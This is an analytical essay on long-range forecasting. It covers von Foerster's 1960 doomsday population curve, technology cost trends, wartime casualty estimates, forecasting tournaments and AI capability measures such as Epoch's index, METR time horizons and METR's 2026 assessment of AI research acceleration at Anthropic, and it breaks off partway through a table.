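A reference class needs enough independent cases. If four of 50 technologies had a large jump, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 3% to 19%, even if every case was judged correctly. With no explosions among three general-purpose technologies, the true rate could still be as high as 63% at the same confidence level. Related cases, such as the four Atlantic crossings, add less information than independent ones.

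The cases should also work in a similar way to the one being forecast. To test this, a forecaster can name the feature that produced the outcome and check whether the new case has it. Aircraft and missiles caused jumps in the record because they could not enter it until they had enough range. They are therefore a good guide to a technology that has to pass a similar threshold, but not to one that people can use a little at a time.

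Finally, the forecaster should define the reference class before looking at the outcomes, by writing down where the list of cases comes from, what counts as a success and how to count the opportunities. The forecaster should then keep every case, including the dull ones. The table applies these tests to the main classes discussed above.

| Reference class | Cases | Similar mechanism to AI? | Chosen without regard to outcome? |
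|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' trends | 38 | Mixed | No, the group sought out jumps |
| Technologies on the Wikipedia list | 50 | Mixed | Mostly, though failures are missing |
| Goals of scientific fields | 11 | Fairly similar | No, all 11 succeeded |
| General-purpose technologies | 3 | Disputed | No, people add a technology once it has spread |
| Changes of growth mode | 2 | Disputed | No, the outcome defines the class |

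None of them passes all three tests. Davidson suggests a study that would come closer. It would list the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century and check how well his method would have predicted their arrival. The list would include failures, because people in 1920 could not have known which technologies would fail.

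## How forecasts from trends and from cases have turned out

Most long-range forecasts of economic growth can't be scored yet because their dates are still decades away. A well-known forecast of world population can be scored, because its date passed on 13 November 2026. The record also includes many forecasts of the costs of single technologies, a few wartime estimates, and the results of forecasting tournaments.

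### The population curve of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy another source. They then fitted a superexponential curve:

population = 179 billion / (years left until 2026.87)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that population roughly doubles each time the remaining years halve. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling would take about 33 years and the one after that about 17. The curve differed from the 24 estimates by about 7% on average, and the date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. Von Foerster chose the exact day partly as a joke. He looked near the middle of that range for a Friday the thirteenth, and 13 November was also his birthday, according to a news report from *Science* in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts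 World Will End Next Month* (2026).

Von Foerster and his two co-authors also claimed a successful hindcast, a test that uses only data from before some past date. They wrote that, with the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But they measured these errors against their own predicted date of 2026, not an observed event. The test is useful for showing that early and late data point to similar dates, but that consistency doesn't mean the curve will be right about the next fifty years.

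The next table compares the curve with the years in which world population passed each round number.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 | −6% |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 | −11% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 | −6% |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 | +13% |
| 2011 | 12 | 7 | +71% |
| 2022 | 42 | 8 | +420% |

The curve predicted population well for three decades, and if anything it was too low. The historian Alan MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), writes that it was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts through the 1970s and 1980s, and that population began to fall behind it around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has population still above the curve in 1994. The two were so close by then that the answer depends on which population figures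 one uses. Harold Dorn, a public health expert, had predicted in 1962 that events would discredit the forecast in record time, but it held up for about thirty more years.

The early success is less impressive in light of growth rates. Between 1960 and 1987, the curve and the real population both grew by about two-thirds. But growth on the curve sped up from 1.5% a year to 2.5%, while real growth peaked at about 2.1% in the late 1960s and then slowed as birth rates fell. The curve grew too slowly at first and too fast later, and the two errors cancelled. Steady growth of 1.9% a year from 1960 would have given 5.0 billion people in 1987 and just over 6.2 billion in 1999, which is at least as accurate as the curve for 1987 and clearly more accurate for 1999. The decades of success are therefore evidence that population kept growing quickly, but not that growth accelerated, which was the unusual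 part of the forecast.

Comparing growth rates would also have revealed the problem sooner. From about 1977 the curve required growth of more than 2% a year, and actual growth never reached that rate again. Anyone who compared only the totals would not have noticed a problem until the 1990s. Roodman's model of world output now shows a similar gap between fitted and actual growth.

The margin of 5.5 years was also much too narrow. It allowed for errors in the population estimates but not for the possibility that growth would stop following the curve. Even within that family of curves, the date was uncertain. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve with a slightly different exponent and a doomsday around 2100 fits the data reasonably well. More data would not have helped either. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko used figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023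 and found that the hyperbolic stretch began around 1700 and gives a doomsday date of 2030.

Von Foerster may not have meant any of this as a prediction. The article's subtitle says that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown", and the article ends by calling for a birth rate of about half the 1960 level. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half of what it was then. Rocha, who discussed the article with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that he wanted to show the hopelessness of a fixed model and to prompt action. On that account, von Foerster did not make a naive mistake, but his intent does not make the method more reliable, and other people used it at face value in textbooks for decades.

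### What the demographers did differently

Professional demographers usually project births, deaths and migration for each country and add up the results, rather than fitting a curve to the world total, so they are forecasting from granular data. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) assessed past world projections, the longest of which covered 40 years and was off by 4%. Over the same 40 years, the doomsday curve went from slightly too low to about 15% too high.

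The demographers' advantage comes partly from their subject. According to the National Academies report, most people alive today will still be alive in thirty or forty years, so much of the future population can already be counted. Errors for different countries also partly cancel out. Neither advantage applies fully to forecasts of economic growth. A new technology has no equivalent of the people already born, and a breakthrough that spreads everywhere makes every country's forecast wrong in the same direction.

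Demographers made large mistakes about particular places despite having detailed data. Keilman (1998) describes an assessment of six rounds of United Nations projections, which had consistently overestimated population growth in developing countries after 1960, mainly because growth in China slowed much faster than anyone had assumed. But the demographers could correct the birth rate for China and keep the rest of their model, while forecasters using the doomsday curve could only abandon it or pick a later date.

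### Hindcasts of technology costs

Trend forecasts have been most accurate for the costs of individual technologies. Moore's law and Wright's law are two simple, alternative rules for forecasting these costs. Under Moore's law, in its general form, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, named after an engineer who studied aircraft production in the 1930s, cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles.

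Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested these and four other formulas in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They used cost and production figures for 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, with some energy technologies and computer hardware. For each past year, they fitted each formula to the data up to then and compared its forecasts with the later costs. Wright's law made the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind.

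The two rules are hard to separate because production tends to grow exponentially. Suppose production grows by 30% a year, so that it doubles every 2.6 years, and each doubling cuts cost by 20%. Cost then falls by about 8% every year, and both rules fit perfectly. They would disagree only if production suddenly sped up or stalled. Forecasters would most like to know which rule is right in those cases, but the data contain few of them. A government deciding whether to subsidise a technology to make it cheaper also needs to know whether Wright's law is causal, and good hindcasts don't establish that.

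Farmer and François Lafond went further in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), by working out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady downward drift: each year cost falls by the usual percentage, plus or minus a shock. A forecast then goes wrong for two reasons. Future shocks add up, and the forecaster has only estimated the drift from a limited number of past years. With *K* for the typical size of a yearly shock, *m* for the number of yearly changes in the record, and *h* for the number of years ahead:

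variance of the forecast error = *K*² × (*h* + *h*²/*m*)

The *h* comes from future shocks and the *h*²/*m* from error in the estimated drift. The second term is larger once the forecast covers more years than the record. For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond found that cost had fallen by about 10% a year, with yearly shocks of about 15%. The table applies the formula to shocks of that size. An entry of 2 means the actual cost has about a two-thirds chance of lying between half and double the forecast.

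| Years ahead | Typical error factor with 5 yearly changes | Typical error factor with 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 34 | 5.4 |

Based on 33 years of data, solar panels are forecast to cost between about 6% and 32% of today's price in twenty years. That range is wide, but it rules out solar panels staying as expensive as they are now.

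Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with hindcasts for 53 technologies, mostly up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. Once they had scaled the errors by how erratic each technology was, and allowed for one year's shock partly carrying over into the next, the errors for all 53 followed roughly the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore say in advance how wrong a forecast is likely to be, and be about right, which matters more than the accuracy of any one forecast. Von Foerster's margin of 5.5 years was not a reliable guide to his error.

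Farmer and Lafond's results call for caution because the researchers began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly improved. The results therefore apply to technologies already known to be getting cheaper. The data also leave out technologies that failed early, because a product could be included only after someone had made it for years.

### Experts against cost curves

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021), Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues tested whether specialists forecast the costs of energy technologies better than extrapolation from past trends does. They took surveys in which specialists had given a range for a technology's future cost, and made their own forecasts from versions of Moore's and Wright's laws with the data available at the time. They then compared both with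 actual costs in 2019 for six technologies, including solar panels, wind turbines and nuclear power.

The statistical forecasts were generally closer to the actual costs than the experts' forecasts were. The statistical ranges were also wider and included the actual cost more often, while the experts were overconfident. But both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policy and market changes had sped up progress across the energy sector, which the earlier cost data did not reflect and the experts did not expect.

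Detailed models of the energy system did worse. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way et al., 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. Over the decade, solar power became about 80% cheaper, compared with 23% in the average projection and the 65% that simply extending a fall of 10% a year would have given. The modelers knew far more about power grids than any trend line contains, but many of them used that knowledge to set limits on how cheap or widespread solar power could get, and those limits turned out to be mistaken.

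This is fairly strong evidence for favoring trends over specialist judgment in forecasts of this kind. The forecasts concern one number about ten years ahead, and nothing had stopped the process that was cutting costs.

### The air raids that planners expected

One famous failed forecast was based on historical episodes instead. Between the wars, British planners had to estimate how many civilians would die if Germany bombed their cities, and their only direct evidence was the air raids of the First World War. *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), Richard Titmuss's volume of the official history of the Second World War, describes how they used this evidence.

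German aircraft and airships dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain in the First World War, killing 1,413 people and injuring about 3,400. That is 16 casualties per ton. But the planners were worried about London, and the raids there had been much worse. Two daylight raids in the summer of 1917 caused 121 casualties per ton. In 1924 the Air Staff settled on 50 casualties per ton, a third of them deaths, and that figure survived with little change until 1939. By 1937 planners were expecting an attack that would last 60 days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At 50 casualties per ton, those totals correspond to 600 tons of bombs a day:

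600 tons × 60 days × 50 = 1.8 million casualties

Bombs, flying bombs and rockets killed about 60,600 civilians in Britain during the war. Germany used roughly 70,000 tons of them, so each ton killed fewer than one person on average, but the planners had allowed for about 17.

That twentyfold error has two parts. The planners took their rate from the worst raids, and relying on the most dramatic episodes is a common problem with case studies. Using the average for the whole First World War, 4.7 deaths per ton, would have made their estimate about 3.5 times lower. The remaining factor of more than five came from changes between the wars. In 1917 the bombs fell on crowded streets with hardly any warning, and people came out to watch. By 1940 there were sirens, shelters and a blackout, and many children had left the cities. The bombs were probably larger too, and one large bomb tends to kill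 fewer people than the same weight of small ones spread over a wider area.

The planners also misjudged how people would react. In 1938 a group of psychiatrists told the Ministry of Health to expect three to four million psychiatric cases within six months of the start of bombing, far more than occurred.

The planners' casualty estimate proved too high partly because it prompted some of the shelters and evacuations that reduced casualties. It was also reasonable to prepare for the worst case, but the planners were wrong to use a worst case from a handful of raids as their central estimate and leave it unchanged for fifteen years. A range of 5 to 120 casualties per ton of bombs would have better reflected the evidence from the First World War, though even that would have been too high.

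### Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments allow a fairer comparison, because many people answer the same questions and are scored by the same rule. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the first large study of this kind, described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. The experts did only slightly better than chance, and worse than simple rules that extrapolated from recent data. Experts who relied on one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

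Later tournaments, sponsored by the US intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015, showed that people can learn to forecast better. Tetlock's team gave some participants a course on probability that took less than an hour and included advice to start from comparison classes and base rates. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Welton Chang and colleagues reported that the course improved accuracy scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. The course taught several techniques at once, and they say future work should find out which ones helped. The tournaments have therefore shown that a package including base rates works, on questions that mostly had answers within a year. The common claim that they have proved the value of base rates themselves is a bit too strong.

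Over longer periods, the value of case knowledge seems to depend on the subject. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and three colleagues examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. A plausible explanation is that a weapons programme takes years and leaves traces that a specialist can follow, while borders tend to move after sudden crises.

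Good general forecasters have found AI progress hard to predict. In August 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best system at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%. They had not expected a score of about 50% until 2025.

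The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. Its participants included 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) and 80 experts on AI and other risks. In 2025 the institute compared their forecasts with what had happened. The table shows the average probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
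|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH by mid-2025 | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. This fits the idea that superforecasters lean on base rates, which mislead when a field is progressing faster than it did in the past. The tournament can't confirm that explanation, because it did not measure how each person reached an answer. A forecaster who extended the trend in AI scores might have done better than one who asked how often experts' grand predictions come true, though both could call their method an outside view.

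The same participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the AI questions don't justify raising all estimates of technological progress. They also don't justify always giving specialists more weight, because superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all the settled questions. A narrower conclusion is better supported. In a field where spending and performance are both growing quickly, a forecast that starts from how such fields usually behave is likely to be too low, and specialists' forecasts may be too low as well.

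### Where the record runs out

The different kinds of evidence here cover very different amounts of ground.

| Kind of forecast | Cases with known outcomes | Usual horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one technology, from its trend | More than 50 technologies | Up to 20 years | Useful, with errors of roughly predictable size |
| Cost of one technology, from experts | A few energy technologies | About 10 years | Too cautious and too confident |
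| World population, from births and deaths | About a dozen UN projections for 2000 | Up to 40 years | Mostly within a few percent |
| World population, from one hyperbolic curve | 1 | 66 years | Good for 30 years, then useless |
| Political events, from trained forecasters | Hundreds of questions | Under a year | Clearly better than untrained people |
| A new growth regime for the whole economy | None scored in advance | Decades | Unknown |

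Only the last row bears on transformative technology, and it is nearly empty. Hanson's prediction from data up to 1900 and Roodman's from data up to 1700 are hindcasts, because both men already knew about the Industrial Revolution when they chose their equations. People who lived through its beginnings did not foresee it. Adam Smith, Malthus and Ricardo wrote while British industry was taking off and knew more about the British economy of their day than any modern historian can recover, yet all three expected growth to end eventually in a stationary state.

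The success of forecasts in the upper rows only partly carries over to the last row. Cost trends work as forecasts because many firms keep making the same kind of product and finding small improvements. A ten-year forecast of the price of computing therefore belongs with the forecasts for the 53 technologies and deserves a good deal of trust. A forecast of how that computing will affect world output deserves less, because the effect depends on whether the economy's limits stay where they are, which cost curves don't measure.

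Short-run accuracy doesn't settle disagreements about the long run either. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between how well participants in the 2022 tournament did on the questions settled by 2025 and how dangerous they thought AI would be by 2100. The three years of results did show that almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would progress on benchmarks.

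## AI capability trends and detailed evidence about AI at work

Trends in AI capability go back only a few years, but they come from direct tests of AI systems rather than guesses about the distant past. Forecasters rely mainly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research group Epoch AI, and the time horizon, a measure of task length from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Detailed evidence from inside AI companies, some of it made public in the autumn of 2026, gives a much less tidy picture.

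### How the two measures work

A benchmark, or standard test for AI, is useful for only a few years, because models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI gets around this by combining 41 benchmarks. It works out how hard each one is from models that have taken several of them, and a model scores higher by doing well on the harder ones. For a similar index of maths tests, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula:

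chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Going from 10% to 50% takes the same gain in ability as going from 50% to 90%.

The units are arbitrary, because Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the record from 169 to 174, which beat that trend. At the old pace, a five-point gain takes about four months. One record is weak evidence of a new pace, because each score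 has a margin of error. For example, in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with a range of about 152 to 158.

A single score also hides what a model is good at. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles but do little better than chance on specialist science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single index can rank people and models correctly on both, so the analysis uses four scales.

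METR measures tasks by how long they take people. Its tests range from 66 snippets of software work that take 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts make progress within eight hours. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that timing human experts puts easy and hard tests on one scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version.

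A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. METR had so little data on long tasks that the upper limit for the 50% figure was over 20 hours. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the best 80% horizon was about four hours by early 2026. He also gives a rule of thumb that each five-point gain on Epoch AI's index goes with one doubling of the 80% horizon, so at 14 points a year the horizon would double every 4.3 months.

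### One acceleration or a continuing one

METR originally found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later estimate of about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Epoch AI's index has also risen about 90% faster since April 2024.

Epoch AI tested eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of capability to find out what kind of acceleration this was. It judged each curve by repeatedly fitting it to earlier data and checking its predictions for the next six months. On three measures, a pair of straight lines did best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. On the fourth measure, where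 models get only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, a single straight line did best.

This is the argument about the Industrial Revolution on a smaller scale. A pair of lines describes a phase change, while the accelerating curves describe progress that keeps speeding up. Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves also predicted well, so the scores alone don't show which description is right. A six-month test is also a weak guide to the next ten years.

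Known developments in the technology support the phase-change explanation, at least for 2024. Companies began to give models more computing time per answer and to rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. This training works best where a computer can check the answer. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, so Epoch AI warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

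### No trend leads straight to full automation

Erdil and Besiroglu, in whose growth theory explosive growth depends on AI that can do nearly all work, don't think any existing trend shows when that AI will arrive. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil said that AI had automated only a tiny share of the economy, so extending that trend would suggest that full automation is centuries away. He rejects that forecast, and also rejects simply extending the recent trend lines to 2027 or 2030.

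The two preferred to count major new abilities. Besiroglu listed game-playing, language, and reasoning with code and maths, which arrived about once every three years. AI might still lack three abilities: staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and understanding images, sound and text together as people do. At the same pace, gaining these would take about nine years.

But the computing power used for the largest models had meanwhile grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude, so each ability had required about a thousandfold increase. Besiroglu thought it could grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres took a sizeable share of world output. At the same rate, that would be enough for one more ability rather than three.

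The table compares these approaches. For task length, it shows when AI would reach an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours), starting from four-hour tasks in April 2026.

| Trend | Assumed pace | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy automated | 0.1 percentage points a year (invented) | Full automation in about 1,000 years |
| Major abilities, three missing | One every three years | All three by 2034 |
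| Major abilities, three missing | One per thousandfold rise in computing power | One more, then a long wait |
| Task length | Doubles every 7 months | Year-long tasks in 2031 |
| Task length | Doubles every 3.5 months | Year-long tasks in 2028 |

Even a single data series can give very different forecasts, depending on the growth assumed. If AI does 0.5% of all work now, full automation is about a thousand years away at a gain of 0.1 percentage points a year, but about five years away if the share triples annually. A system that can complete year-long software tasks might also still be unable to run a hospital ward, so reaching that mark would not amount to full automation.

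Counting abilities helps forecasters consider what AI still lacks, but nobody has defined what counts as a major ability. Someone could count reasoning, code and maths as three abilities rather than one, which would make progress look much faster. Erdil himself expected AI to be able to do literally everything a remote worker can by around 2045. At one ability every three years, AI would gain six or seven more by then, about twice as many as Besiroglu named.

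### How those expectations have fared

In early 2025, Erdil and his colleague Barnett revisited forecasts Erdil had made in November 2023, two of which had already proved too cautious. He had expected AI to take about twice as long to reach a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as seemed likely by early 2025. He had also guessed that the leading AI companies might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years' time, but by 2025 he thought they would reach that level of revenue in 2028 or 2029.

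He considered his mistake about revenue the more informative one, because customers pay for useful work, while mathematicians do only a tiny part of the economy's work. He had wrongly expected growth to slow as the companies got bigger, and it has since sped up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the revenue growth of leading AI companies at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year. Erdil expected the company to earn about $12 billion in 2025, and tripling each year from there would take it past $100 billion in 2027, two years earlier than OpenAI itself forecast.

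Barnett asked whether Erdil should "update all the way", since his forecasts kept moving in the same direction. Before he knew much about AI, Erdil might have said it would take 200 years for the economy to grow by 30% a year. His estimate for AI that can do any remote job had fallen from 40 years in 2023 to about 30. Erdil replied that he had not changed his mind often enough to suspect a bias. That was a fair answer in 2025, but revenue figures since then make it harder to defend.

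His main reason for caution was that AI had improved far less at acting independently than at maths. In early 2025, Claude could explain how to get through a cave in the video game Pokémon Red and still spend days stuck in it. AI agents have improved a lot since then. Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if AI could finish an unfamiliar new video game, or do long tasks in many fields, not just software. Evidence from software companies and freelance work now partly meets the second condition. Their economic forecasts can't be scored yet. Erdil expected growth above 5% a year to be about 35 years away, and Barnett 10 to 15.

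### METR's estimate for Anthropic

If AI speeds up AI research, capability could grow faster than any trend fitted to earlier data would predict. METR examined this at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup was 1.3 times or 3 times.

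The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that different choices in the analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or it may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with the leaders, which would make its progress look faster than progress at the frontier.

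The public can't use the highest-scoring models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models from the second half of 2026. An earlier Anthropic estimate, which left out the newest of them, was 1.7. In *dprkay's Shortform*, one reader, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph with different sets of models and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fitted quite well. Anthropic's scores are therefore compatible with both a phase change and a moderate lasting acceleration.

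METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this estimate highly uncertain. If it is right, then without AI's help Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. The two findings are compatible if the extra money went to staff, data and experiments.

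More detailed measures of productivity at Anthropic give much larger numbers. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff were adding eight times as much code a day as before coding agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company thinks this figure overstates the productivity gain. In Anthropic's March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was a fourfold gain.

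The gains were 12-fold, eightfold and fourfold for people, and twofold for the models. This resembles what happened on GitHub, where far more code led to only slightly more finished software. The METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues from standard economic models that eight times as much code implies that researchers are at least twice as productive, if the code is as good and concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. His conclusion depends heavily on the code's quality and concision, and more productive researchers may still have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments.

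METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study and isn't confident. The commentator Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. That extrapolation goes well beyond the data, because one doubling of the pace shows that AI can help, but not that each improvement will lead to another at least as large.

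### What the redactions hide

METR had far better access than outside researchers usually get. It saw scores for unreleased models, computing budgets, staff numbers, measures of training efficiency and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

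That is a reasonable concern, but readers are left with a conclusion and little of the evidence for it. Suppose METR would report a doubling in 80% of cases where one had happened and in 20% of cases where it hadn't. The report would then be four times as likely if the doubling were real, so a reader who started at 50% should move to 80%. Seeing the underlying data might make readers much more or much less confident than that. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full disclosure would probably not end the disagreement.

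The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version stated that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was probably too high, though it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report understated the acceleration. A factor of 1.97 is almost 2, but a reader of the public version could easily have imagined 1.3. The difference also mattered for safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's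 Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google DeepMind's own AI research, although AI had automated parts of it. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) adds that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

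According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the faster pace of Gemini's development at the end of November to advances in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors.

The two accounts may be compatible. Google released several more models after the October report, so Kavukcuoglu was partly describing newer work. AI could also have contributed substantially even though the index rose steadily. In the growth theory that Davidson favours, steady progress takes more and more research effort, so AI's help might have kept the index from slowing. Still, the October finding deserves more weight, because it came from a formal assessment, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining in a newspaper interview why his products had improved.

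Google's staff can see failures at Google that an outside evaluator might miss, but they also choose what to publish. METR is independent, but it studied only one company, which had agreed to give it access. A forecaster can't infer much about the whole industry from either result. METR's evidence is consistent with Anthropic speeding up while its main rivals are not.

### Success on real tasks

OpenAI and Google have also published how often AI succeeds at tasks their own staff give it. Naam compares these results with time horizons extrapolated from capability scores. At Google, AI could handle tasks of about 9 minutes with 80% success, while the extrapolated horizon was 41 times as long. At OpenAI, the figure at the same success rate was 16 minutes after Naam adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long.

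Part of the gap comes from how each side measures time. METR's task lengths are based on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. Allowing for the full tenfold difference would shrink OpenAI's gap from 33-fold to about threefold. The rest is probably because real work is messier, with vague instructions and results that no computer can check.

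A fixed 33-fold gap between benchmark and real-world time horizons would delay a forecast only modestly, because 33-fold is about five doublings. If the real-world horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026 doubled every 3.5 to 7 months, AI would manage year-long tasks between 2030 and 2034, instead of between 2028 and 2031. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. If that slower growth continued, AI would not manage year-long tasks until well after 2034.

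Four months is a short period, though, and staff may have changed what they asked for. People tend to hand over harder work as they come to trust a tool, which can hold down the success rate even as the tool improves. A fairer test would give each new model the same set of past tasks, including those that earlier models failed.

### A measure that lagged and then jumped

The Remote Labor Index avoids part of that problem by using a standard set of whole projects. AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients paid professionals to do, and the score is the percentage on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for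 both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The low score in October 2025 accurately measured what agents could do then, but it was a poor predictor of what they would do a year later. Arithmetic may explain why. Suppose a project has 20 steps, failing any one of them spoils the result, and the failure rate per step halves every six or seven months.

| Failure rate per step | Projects completed |
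|---|---|
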